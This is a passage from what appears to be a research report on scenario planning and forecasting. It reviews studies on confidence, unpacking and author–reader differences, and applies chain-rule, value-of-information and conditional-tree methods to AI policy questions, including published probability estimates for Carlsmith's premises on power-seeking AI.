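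Having several explanations can also make people stop looking for more information. In two experiments, Litchfield and Fan gave participants a manager's complaint that employees throughout a burger chain were stealing food. Participants who produced more than one explanation gave more detailed alternatives and were more willing to wait and gather information. But having several good explanations also made some people feel they needed no more data. A planning team with four polished scenarios could easily feel the same.

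### Planners before and after

Few researchers have tested full scenario exercises, and the early results conflict. Paul Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students choose strategic issues and forecast related quantities, such as profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) had psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population or Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

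Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two reasons for the conflict: only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. The measures also differed, since a range shows how far off a forecaster thinks the answer might be, while a confidence rating shows how confident she is in her best guess. Someone who has read four detailed stories could reasonably feel better informed and still widen her range.

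Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies with company executives, government planners and other specialists whom American transport agencies had invited to help choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. Each then read one of three or four scenarios, spent a morning discussing it in a group, and in the afternoon heard how the same investments had fared in the other scenarios. The experts then answered the original questions again.

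In the study at an ocean port, average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, but 198 of 285 individual judgments (69.5%) changed. In the study at a state transport department, 55.1% of 343 judgments changed and "no" recommendations rose from 69 to 94, again with no significant shift in overall confidence. A researcher who looked only at averages would have missed these changes.

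Experts became more favourable to an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had worked through, and less favourable if it did not. How much their views changed depended on how confident they had been beforehand. But Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so, as in Carroll's election experiment, the scenario an expert received was not evidence about what would happen. Some experts may have learned something general about an investment, such as a use for a rail line they had not considered, while others may have given too much weight to the scenario they had spent the morning on.

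After seeing all the scenarios, the experts also preferred more flexible ways to make particular investments, as robust decision making would recommend. This may be the most useful result for planners, but it is about preferences. The studies had no control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice, and the experts reported their confidence in a recommendation, not the probability of a future. The studies therefore can't show whether the workshops would have made a forecast better or worse.

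### Asking for surprises

Because judging each scenario's probability causes so much trouble, some planners ask about something else, usually plausibility, which is supposed to give people more room to imagine. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*. Their participants worked through a simulated intuitive-logics exercise about either further waves of coronavirus in Britain or the British housing market. For each cluster of driving forces, they gave a low and a high value for the result, such as the number of deaths. Depending on the group, these values had to be extreme yet still "probable", "plausible" or "surprising".

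Values from the "probable" and "plausible" groups did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis found that participants understood the two words similarly. The "surprising" group gave more extreme values than either. If participants in real workshops also treat "probable" and "plausible" alike, planners who ask for plausibility to avoid the narrowing effect of probability may get the narrowing anyway.

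Recording surprise also avoids the problem of totals. The economist G. L. S. Shackle argued in the 1940s that people facing an uncertain choice should grade each outcome by how much it would surprise them. These grades don't have to add up to anything, so a planner who thinks of a fifth future can grade it without changing the other four grades. But for the same reason, a minister can't use the grades to decide how to divide a budget among the five futures. Derbyshire and colleagues also didn't test whether the wider values were more accurate. Someone might widen the range by saying that house prices could fall by 95%, without having learned anything about house prices. Asking for surprises seems useful for generating scenarios, but a poor replacement for the estimates that come later.

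### Repairing the numbers

The simplest fix is to divide each probability by the sum, which brings the total back to 100%. Combined with averaging, this made the intelligence analysts in Mandel's experiment much more accurate, but they all had the same fixed list of hypotheses. When one side of a question has more branches than the other, the adjustment hides the distortion without removing it. Suppose an expert gives Canada's survival 80% and its break-up 20%. She then splits the break-up into four versions and gives each 15%, which brings the total to 140%. Dividing by 1.4 puts survival at 57% and break-up at 43%, more than twice her original estimate for break-up.

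Tetlock's foxes had this problem. According to Collins, they did not return to their original answers after adjusting their probabilities to add up to 1, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. The Stanford doctors, who had to make their answers total 100% from the start, also gave different answers to the short and long lists.

Another remedy is to ask for the probability that the event won't happen (the complement). Asking for this alone achieves little, because people's probabilities for an event and its complement already add up to about 100%, as the Toronto students' 78% and 21% did. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend unpacking the complement, which means listing the ways the event could fail to happen, so that people compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. In the invented example about halting training runs, this lowered the estimate from 33% to 25%. The method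 depends on the two lists being fairly matched, and nobody has a rule for how many reasons for no new power equal four routes to it. An organiser could therefore push the estimate down by listing many more reasons than routes.

A residual outcome helps less than it should because people give it too little probability. Derbyshire and colleagues also point out that a category called "other" doesn't stop anyone from being surprised by what is in it, and they want planners to move as many possibilities as they can from there to the explicit list. That is sound advice for generating scenarios, but when a team is estimating probabilities, each possibility added to the list is further unpacking and draws attention to itself. A team could instead set the residual's probability from experience, by going back to old scenario sets with broad, clearly defined outcomes and counting how often none of those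 outcomes covered what happened.

The last repair is to average the two kinds of estimate, since both have faults. A packed estimate, which covers the whole event in a single phrase, tends to be too low if the estimator has forgotten some of the routes to it. An unpacked estimate, the sum of her figures for the separate routes, tends to be too high because considering each route separately inflates its figure. In the training-run example the estimates were 20% and 40%, so the average is 30%. If the true chance is 25%, the average is as close as the better of the two. If it is 15%, the average is off by 15 points and the packed estimate by only 5. With a squared penalty such as the Brier score, the average always does at least as well as the expected result of picking one of the two at random, but it can do much worse than the better one.

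Averaging works only if the estimator gives her packed estimate while she still thinks of the event as a single phrase. She can't go back to that after working through four routes, so the team has to record her overall figure before showing her the list. If the team splits the four routes into eight, their sum will probably rise, and the average will rise by half as much, so someone also needs to settle the list before anyone has seen a number.

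## Whether a second person judges a scenario better than its author

Organisations often ask someone other than the author to assess a plan before they carry it out, partly because they assume that an uninvolved person will judge its chances better. Separation by person rests on the same assumption about scenarios. Psychologists have tested this assumption on much smaller judgments, such as guessing a country's name or choosing a drug dose. The second person did better in some of these experiments and worse in others, and the likely reasons are relevant to deciding what an estimator should see.

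### Authors who remember the runners-up

In 1994 Derek Koehler asked people open-ended questions, such as which film was most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture. Some people, the authors, gave an answer and said how likely it was to be right. Others, the readers, saw an author's answer and judged its probability. Koehler and Harvey (1997), in *Confidence Judgments by Actors and Observers*, report that the authors were less confident in their answers than the readers were. On a large set of general-knowledge questions, the authors were also less overconfident and better calibrated, and they had better resolution, meaning that their probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly.

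Koehler's explanation comes from support theory. An author choosing a film usually considers several, and she still has the runners-up in mind when she gives a probability. The reader compares the named film with "some other film", a vague phrase that attracts little support. Two further results fit this account. When authors and readers both saw a fixed list of options, the authors were more confident than the readers. When authors did an unrelated task between answering and judging, their confidence rose to about the readers' level, perhaps because they had forgotten the runners-up.

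The effect of the delay complicates separation by stage. A team that writes scenarios in March and estimates their probabilities in April may have lost what made its judgment better than a stranger's. But Koehler and Harvey did not find the effect when they looked for it again, perhaps because the authors they tested spent the delay on more questions of the same kind.

Koehler's 1994 results need not conflict with his earlier conclusion, in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, that supposing a hypothesis to be true raises confidence in it. Picking a favourite from several candidates is a different task from explaining an outcome that someone else has chosen, and scenario writers do both. CFG's team had discarded most of its 512 combinations and knew a good deal about what it had rejected, whereas a writer filling a cell in RAND's grid starts from a given ending. Only the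 first kind of writer resembles the authors in Koehler's 1994 study, and even she may have rejected some stories because they were dull rather than unlikely.

### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

In an earlier experiment, Nigel Harvey and Peter Ayton (1990) had some people play psychiatrists who chose treatments and others play nurses who watched. The nurses judged the treatments' chances better than the psychiatrists did. Koehler and Harvey ran three experiments to find out why the results differed, pairing each author with readers who judged the same answers. Authors identified countries from their outlines and a few statistics, dated historical events, or prescribed drugs to simulated patients. For the dates, half of the participants judged the chance that the true year fell within a set interval around the author's guess, and the other half chose their own intervals. The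 table below gives the results for the set intervals.

The table uses the version of the Brier score in which 1 is the worst possible score. The last column shows the score, p(1 − p), that someone would get by giving every answer the same probability p, where p is the authors' overall success rate.

| Task | Author's confidence | Reader's confidence | Success rate | Author's score | Reader's score | Score from the success rate alone |
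|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 38% | 50% | 32% | 0.115 | 0.208 | 0.218 |
| Dates | 43% | 47% | 23% | 0.227 | 0.270 | 0.177 |
| Treatments | 60% | 53% | 27% | 0.292 | 0.278 | 0.197 |

Authors scored much better than readers on countries and somewhat better on dates. They were more confident than readers on treatments, but scored about the same.

Koehler and Harvey think two effects are involved. The first, discrepant belief, favours the reader. An author picks the answer for which she has the most evidence, and a reader with different knowledge will usually have less evidence for it. Readers should therefore be less confident and, because people tend to be overconfident about hard questions, better calibrated. Their resolution should be no better, since they know no more than the author. The second, differential unpacking, favours the author, who has thought about specific alternatives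 while the reader has not.

On this account, the result depends on how easily a reader can think of alternatives. Few readers will list other countries with a similar outline, but anyone can see that a date might be earlier or later. The account is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways. For example, authors in the clinic had some control over the outcome, and everyone learned the result of each treatment. Koehler and Harvey call their comparison speculative.

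The readers' average confidence was also close to 50% in all three experiments, while the authors' varied from 38% to 60%. Perhaps readers who lack a good reason for any number choose one near the middle of the scale. If so, they would be poor judges of a detailed AI scenario with a true chance of 1%.

### Doctors and nurses

Harvey, Koehler and Ayton (1997), in *Judgments of Decision Effectiveness*, studied the simulated clinic more closely. In their first experiment, the students in each of 30 pairs sat side by side, one as the "doctor" and the other as the "nurse". The doctor treated eight patients ten times each, trying to bring a "happiness index" into the normal range, and both students privately estimated the chance that each treatment would work. Doctors' estimates averaged 62% and nurses' averaged 52%, but only 37% of the treatments worked.

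The nurses had a better Brier score than the doctors (0.235 against 0.288), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their estimates were lower and better calibrated, but had no better resolution, meaning the nurses were no better at telling which treatments would work. Subtracting ten points from every doctor's estimate would have improved the doctors' score to about 0.246, so a mechanical correction would have given most of the benefit of a second person.

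In later experiments, the nurses also proposed treatments. They became as confident as the doctors in the doctors' treatments, and more confident than the doctors in the nurses' treatments (65% against 53% in the second experiment). Only the doctors' treatments went ahead, so nobody learned how the nurses' would have worked. In the last experiment, the researchers reported results for both sides' treatments, and each side was about eight points more confident in its own proposals than its partner was. An evaluator who writes a rival scenario may therefore become overconfident too. She will also get no monthly results to correct her, although the doctors got them and were no less overconfident with their last four patients than with their first four.

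Allwood and Johansson (2004), in *Actor–Observer differences in realism in confidence and frequency judgments*, suspected that earlier differences between authors and readers arose because authors had produced answers while readers had only assessed them. They gave both groups questions with two printed answers. In one experiment, 104 students were overconfident by 4.7 percentage points as authors and 2.4 as readers, but the difference disappeared when the researchers left out the least confident judgments. Overconfidence did not differ significantly in a second experiment with 48 students.

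So being a different person may by itself matter little. The difference between the tasks is more interesting for planners, because a scenario's author has to produce it and a reader does not. Allwood and Johansson also let readers switch to the other answer, which raised accuracy from 65.8% to 70.4% in the first experiment. This is a reason to let evaluators correct a scenario as well as rate it.

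### Taking the outside view

The best-known argument for outsiders comes from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who in 1993 distinguished two ways to forecast. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the likely obstacles, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Their example was a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When a colleague asked the team's curriculum expert about similar teams, he recalled that about 40% had never finished and that none had taken less than seven years. The team ended up taking eight years.

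The expert had earlier given an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. He already knew the relevant history but used it only when someone asked a different question. Entrepreneurs also judge their own businesses differently from similar ones. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) cites a 1988 survey in which a third of entrepreneurs were certain that their own business would succeed, but only 11% were certain about "a business like yours". In the same survey, 85% gave their own business better than even odds, and 48% gave a business like it better than even odds.

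Other studies do compare different people. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported in 1994 that students underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. When students predicted their own finishing times, they concentrated on their plans and neglected how long such work had taken them before. But outsiders do not always have this advantage. Harvey and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which students predicted events in their own and their roommates' first year at university, and were at least as overconfident about their roommates as about themselves. In the experiments by Newby-Clark and colleagues, people who read other students' stories about tax returns made predictions that followed those stories much too closely.

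Consulting the record of similar cases seems to help, but a second person may or may not do so. In Koehler and Harvey's experiments, repeating the authors' success rate for every answer would have beaten both authors and readers on dates and treatments. On countries, readers who studied every outline barely beat that fixed number, while the authors beat it easily. Nobody in the experiments knew the rate in advance, and for AI scenarios there may be no comparable record. An estimator can still look for a record relevant to a single event, for example by counting how often governments have taken the power to halt work in a new industry within a few years.

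### What the finished story leaves out

Suppose an estimator receives the finished story about the stolen weights. Before settling on spies, its author considered a leak by an employee, a serious accident, and a year in which the government did nothing. None of these is in the text, so the estimator compares a vivid account of one future with "something else happens". The vividness may lead her to judge that future more probable.

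The size of the resulting error depends on how strong the missing alternatives are. McKenzie (1997), in *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence*, considers two rival hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. If each looks 80% likely on its own, a person who considers both should give each 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8), or 50%, while someone who never thinks of the rival stays at 80%.

Ignoring the rival hypothesis produced overconfidence on average in McKenzie's simulation of 9,801 combinations of strong and weak hypotheses. This result wasn't obvious in advance, because a person who ignores the rival also ignores the evidence against the rival. When the rival was fully considered, average confidence was 69%, the same as the average chance of being right. Ignoring the rival raised average confidence to 74.7% and lowered the average chance of being right to 63%.

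The obvious remedy, having the estimator think of an alternative after she reads the story, made no difference in any of Koehler and Harvey's three experiments. On countries, readers who did this had an average confidence of 52%, against 50% for ordinary readers. On dates, their alternatives missed the true year by 126 years on average, against 155 for the authors' guesses, yet these readers were no less confident in the authors' guesses.

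The dates suggest that this happened because the first guess pulled the readers towards it. Their alternatives were on average 82 years from the guess they had just seen, while two authors working separately differed by 167 years. The readers may have taken the resulting agreement as independent support. Similarly, an estimator who has read about spies may come up with theft by a different country and feel that she has considered the alternatives.

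Separation by information avoids both the vividness and the pull. An estimator who sees only event B, a federal law or order giving officials the power to halt a training run, has to think of the routes to it herself, much as Koehler's authors did. But she may not think of the theft, and so give too low a figure. If the work is separated only by person, she sees the theft but nothing that the author rejected. No experiment has compared the two arrangements using real scenarios.

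### The costs of a split

The estimator lacks some of what the author knows. In the first clinic experiment, the nurses' estimates varied more than the doctors' in ways unrelated to whether a treatment worked. Harvey and colleagues suggest that the nurses were also guessing at why the doctor had chosen the treatment. An AI scenario may depend on things its author has never written down, such as which security rules engineers routinely ignore.

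An estimator can also misunderstand how a scenario works. Someone who steals a model's weights makes a copy, so the company still has them and keeps operating. An estimator new to AI might think the company has lost its weights, and would then judge how governments respond to a ruined company, when the scenario is about two laboratories running the same model.

A split also affects incentives. If only the estimator receives a Brier score, the author has no incentive to be accurate and may attract readers by being alarming. One remedy is to score authors on their own probability estimates too. Having a stake in the outcome is different from being scored for accuracy, and it can make judgment worse. *Insightful or Wishful* (2010) describes a study in which 481 American lawyers set a minimum goal for a case awaiting trial and estimated their chance of achieving it. They were overconfident overall,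 and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated.

### Tested and untested designs

Some of the lawyers also listed reasons why they might fall short, but this did not improve their calibration. In an early experiment in 1980, listing reasons for and against each answer reduced overconfidence, but Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) note in *Option Fixation* that later researchers had difficulty replicating this result. Sieck and colleagues instead asked people to judge each of two possible answers separately, as if it were the only one, and then combined the two judgments. This reduced overconfidence in two experiments. Estimators could judge a scenario and its main rival in the same way, but someone would need to combine the figures, because probabilities judged separately can add up to far more than 100%.

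*Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006) directly tested the effect of estimating before reading in three experiments. Students dated historical events, some before seeing another person's date and others afterwards. All of them then judged how likely the other person's date was to be roughly right. Both groups had the same information by then, but those who had seen the other date first were more confident in it. They seemed unaware of how far it had shifted what they regarded as their own estimate. The experiments concerned dates, not narratives or future events, but estimating before reading takes almost no extra effort.

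Whether an estimator reads the story or the evidence first probably matters too. Boyle and colleagues gave entrepreneurs four pieces of information about a possible venture, each written to favour neither accepting nor rejecting it. The entrepreneurs tended to read them as supporting whichever choice they already preferred, and so became more confident without good reason. In earlier studies, people's reports of their own bias did not match how biased they were, so warning an estimator about this bias is unlikely to help. An author who chose her ending months ago has probably read a lot of evidence this way. An estimator who starts with the story may do the same, so she should see the evidence first.

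Allwood and Johansson tested the effect of showing readers more than an author's answers. Readers who also saw the author's argument, stated confidence or both became more confident (74.6% on average, against 72.7%) and slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Which kind of information they saw made no clear difference. This modestly supports giving estimators the author's reasoning, which might also prevent mistakes about the mechanism.

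Nobody appears to have tested whether passing on an author's rejected alternatives improves probability estimates. *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks* provides the closest evidence, from an experiment in which 108 undergraduates tried to work out hidden rules. They tested hypotheses best when the experimenter supplied a list, and did worse when the list came from other participants, when they wrote their own, or when they had none. A list of alternatives may therefore help only if the list is good. People who generate hypotheses also tend to greatly overestimate how complete their lists are, so an estimator should not treat an author's rejected alternatives as the only other possibilities.

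A planning team could combine these designs, although no one has tested the combination. The estimator would first receive the wording of event B, look for similar cases and record a probability. She would then read the evidence, then the author's rejected alternatives, and finally the story and the reasoning behind it. She could change her number after each step, but she would have to write down what she had learned.

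## Turning a scenario into questions that can be forecast

Before an estimator can assign a probability to event B, someone has to write down exactly what event B is. This step links scenario generation to probability estimation. The question writer decides which parts of the scenario matter and what evidence will settle them, and the forecaster can only work with the parts included in the question.

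### Five questions from one story

The story of the stolen weights can become five yes/no questions, all with a deadline of 1 January 2029. Events A and B are the third and fifth. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on every event above it in the table having happened.

| Event | Resolves yes if, before the deadline, ... | Probability given the events above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automated research | an American AI company states in a securities filing, sworn testimony or a signed technical report that AI did more than half of the research on one of its models | 50% |
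| 2. Withheld model | an American AI company confirms in one of those ways that it has kept a finished model from all outside customers for six months | 60% |
| 3. Theft (event A) | a US cabinet department accuses a named foreign state, on the record, of stealing the weights of an American company's model | 20% |
| 4. Foreign copy | a US government agency states publicly that a laboratory abroad has run stolen weights from an American model | 50% |
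| 5. Power to halt (event B) | a federal law or executive order takes effect that lets officials stop a training run at a private company | 50% |

Real resolution criteria would be longer, because they have to cover awkward cases. A power to block a model's release wouldn't count for event 5, because the run itself could continue, and an anonymous briefing to a newspaper wouldn't count for event 3. In *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had their question writers look for false positives, where a question resolves yes although the thing people feared hasn't happened, and false negatives, where it resolves no although the thing has happened. Event 3 could produce a false negative if a government discovered that spies had stolen the weights and kept quiet about it.

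### Multiplying the chain

The chain rule gives the probability that all five events happen:

P(1 to 5) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1 to 3) × P(5 | 1 to 4)

With the figures in the table, this is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 1.5%.

Small errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. Raising every estimate by five percentage points increases the product from 1.5% to 2.7%, and lowering every estimate by five points reduces it to 0.75%. With shifts of ten points, the product ranges from 0.3% to 4.5%. Few people can tell whether a probability of this kind is nearer 50% or 60%, so the estimator should treat the 1.5% as a rough guide to the order of magnitude. The smallest estimate needs the most care. Raising the probability of the theft from 20% to 25% increases the product by a quarter, while raising that of event 2 from 60% to 65% increases it by only a twelfth.

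Ignoring dependence causes a much larger error. Suppose the estimator judges each event without assuming the others, and gives them 50%, 40%, 10%, 6% and 15%. These figures are compatible with the ones in the table, because a foreign laboratory is unlikely to be running stolen weights in general but quite likely to be doing so if a theft has already come to light. Multiplying the five separate figures gives 0.018%, which is more than 80 times too low. The separate figures could also give too high an answer if, for example, a company that automates its research then tightens its security, so that the first event makes the third less likely.

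The estimator can check her numbers by taking the events in the opposite order, because the chance of both happening is the same either way. On her earlier figures, events A and B have a 4% chance of both happening, and B has a 14.8% chance overall. So if she learned only that officials had gained the power to halt training runs, she should put the chance of event A at 4/14.8, or 27%. If she says 60% when asked, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

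### The dispute over long chains

Tversky and Kahneman warned that people find detailed stories too believable. The natural correction is to multiply the probabilities of a story's steps, but critics think this often makes the estimate too low.

Their standard example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1 in 64. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized this method in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, after Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave Trump 74%. Yudkowsky accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable at the start, but he finds three faults in the method.

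The first fault is poor conditioning. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be well above the original 50%. Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this find it hard to adjust enough for a surprise they are only imagining. The second fault, which he doesn't think mattered much in Silver's case, is leaving out alternative routes, so that a stage looks necessary when it isn't. The third is a preference for moderate probabilities. To reach the market's 74%, a forecaster would have needed something like 90% and 80% for the last two stages, and many people would think those figures overconfident.

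The preference for moderate numbers can make a product too low or too high. Five steps that each deserve 90% have a joint probability of 59%, but a cautious forecaster who writes 80% for each gets 33%. A forecaster reluctant to go below 20%, however, will overestimate any step that deserves 2%. The direction of the bias depends on whether the true conditional probabilities are mostly high or mostly low, which is often what the two sides disagree about.

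Yudkowsky most harshly criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That seems fair, because hardly anyone has tested whether multiplied estimates of yes/no events are more accurate than direct ones, so both sides argue mainly from examples.

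Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people reportedly fail to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Outside puzzles, success at one stage is usually evidence about the next, and people might get the habit of not multiplying from that experience.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain in the debate about AI risk is from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that beat the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith broke the route from such systems to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the ones before. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, generalists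 selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their aggregated estimates from May 2023 with Carlsmith's own.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
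| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do at least a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The damage grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The breakdown shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters give the first three premises together a probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they give the last three together only 0.5%, against his 25%. Arguing about how hard it is to make AI safe would therefore do little to bring them closer, while arguing about whether people could contain a dangerous system might do a lot. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends breakdowns for a similar reason. Correcting someone else's flawed model is much easier than building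 one, and readers can keep the structure while substituting their own numbers.

Some of the gap comes from the sixth premise, which Carlsmith regards as largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their figures would have more than doubled.

That product is only 0.2%, although their overall figure was 1%. Such a difference can arise without the multiple-stage fallacy or any other mistake, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. For example, three forecasters might give two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. A panel's organiser should therefore multiply each person's figures before combining them.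 Good Judgment's survey also asked the forecasters whether multiplying gave a different answer from estimating the catastrophe directly, and any planning team could ask the same question.

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares then made his own estimates with the same argument split into three steps and into six, and got 77% and 69%. The test involved one person and rough numbers, but his estimate still fell by eight points even though he had this effect in mind.

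Soares also argues that whichever outcome is written as a chain of required conditions gets the low probability. In his example, survival requires 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which gives humanity a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith objects that people might survive without meeting all three conditions, which is the complaint about missing routes applied to Soares's own example.

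Carlsmith's more general reply is that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires three separate unlikely events. Where a hidden factor connects the steps, as Trump's skill as a campaigner may have done, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise and estimate it explicitly.

This seems the right way to settle individual cases. The last three premises are nested, since a permanent loss of human power would almost have to involve a trillion dollars of damage along the way, so they can miss few routes to catastrophe. The second and third premises are more doubtful, because somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, or the safety problem might be easy and a company might botch it anyway. Carlsmith accepts that such cases exist but doubts that they make up close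 to half of the total risk. If they did make up half, his 5% would become 10%, still far below 77%. Most of his disagreement with Soares must therefore come from the probabilities they assign to the premises.

By the same test, 1.5% is a fair estimate for all five events in the stolen-weights example happening together, because the story requires all five. It is far too low for event B alone, which could also happen in other ways and has a probability of about 15%.

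### Question clusters

A chain estimates the chance of one specific story. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed question clusters to detect movement towards a broad future, such as Open season, the safety office's scenario of fast research and free downloads.

Suppose the office gives Open season a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One question in the cluster is whether, by the end of 2027, a downloadable model will match the best private model on the office's tests. The office thinks this has a 60% chance if the world is heading for Open season and a 30% chance if it isn't. A yes is twice as likely in Open season as elsewhere, so it would double the odds to 1 to 2 and raise the probability to 33%. A yes to another question with the same two figures would double the odds again and raise the probability to 50%.

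That last step is correct only if the second answer adds new information. If the second question is whether a million people will download a model that strong, a yes to the first makes a yes to the second very likely in any future, so the estimate should stay close to 33%. Treating related events as independent made the chain's answer too low, but in a cluster it makes the office too confident, because the same evidence is counted several times. Ten questions about downloads can easily be less informative than three that cover downloads, prices and law.

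### How much one answer is worth

A scenario can produce hundreds of questions, but forecasters have time for only a few. They can choose by value of information, which measures how much an estimator expects the answer to one question to change her estimate of something else.

The main estimate here is the probability of event B, 14.8%, and the question is whether event A happens. The answer has a 10% chance of being yes, which would raise the estimate by 25.2 points to 40%, and a 90% chance of being no, which would lower it by 2.8 points to 12%. On average, the answer will move the estimate by 0.10 × 25.2 + 0.90 × 2.8, or about 5 points. The expected rise and the expected fall must be equal, because an estimator who expected the answer to raise her estimate should have raised it already.

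A question that is equally likely to resolve yes or no, and would change her estimate to 16% or 13.6%, moves it by an average of 1.2 percentage points. A question about a dramatic event that would take her estimate to 90%, but has a one in a thousand chance of happening, moves it by an average of only 0.15 points. A good question needs both a real chance of a surprising answer and a real effect on her estimate if she gets one.

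McCaslin and colleagues use a version that gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. For a move from p to q, it measures the distance

D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

and averages this over the possible answers. For event A, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.187 + 0.90 × 0.0033, or about 0.022. They then divide by the value of an answer that settled the main question completely, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), or 0.419 here. Event A therefore resolves about 5% of the uncertainty about event B. That sounds poor, but it would have ranked second among the 23 questions that their superforecasters rated.

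The measure captures how far an answer would move an estimate, but a planner also needs to consider whether it would change her decision. Suppose the safety office will hire lawyers only if the chance of event B passes 30%. A question that would move the estimate to either 5% or 25%, with equal chances, has twice the average movement of the question about event A. But neither answer would change the decision, whereas a yes on event A would.

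### Conditional trees

FRI built its conditional trees to find questions with high value of information. The main question was whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Interviewers spent about an hour each with 21 experts, most of them worried about AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability for the main question, then described events at successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, that were at least 10% likely and would raise that probability a lot. A separate team turned these events into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each one that passed the screening. The project thus had different people imagine the events, write the questions and estimate the probabilities.

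McCaslin and colleagues compared the questions from the interviews with popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The platforms choose questions that people like to forecast and don't try to maximise this measure of informativeness, so their questions were a fairly easy baseline to beat.

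The rankings of individual questions are much less reliable. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, travel or housing. Its average score was 3.55%, but one superforecaster's score was 25% and the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The superforecaster with the high score thought the event had a 0.5% chance and would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, so half of the extinction risk this person saw came from cases in which the event happened.

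The value of information also depends on whose mind the answer is meant to change. In the study, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. The superforecasters responded most to concrete harm, while the experts responded more to whether anyone had aligned advanced AI, meaning made it reliably do what people intend. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports a similar split between worried and sceptical participants. If an organiser lets only one group rate the questions, the other group may be able to ignore the resulting list.

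Building the tree may itself have changed the estimates. Some months after the main survey, seven of the superforecasters worked through all 16 combinations of four events, with probabilities that had to add up to 100%. Their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. Two people accounted for the rise from their earlier estimates, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that either recent events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios could explain the rise. If it was the exercise, it may have reminded them of routes to extinction they had missed, or it may have inflated their estimates, as Tetlock found when his experts divided the break-up of Canada into more specific scenarios.

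### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

RAND and Metaculus's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* (2026) combines these pieces into a five-step cycle, with roles for subject experts, forecasters, project managers and the officials who will use the results.

1. **Scoping.** The team agrees on the topic, the goals, the timeline and who the work is for.
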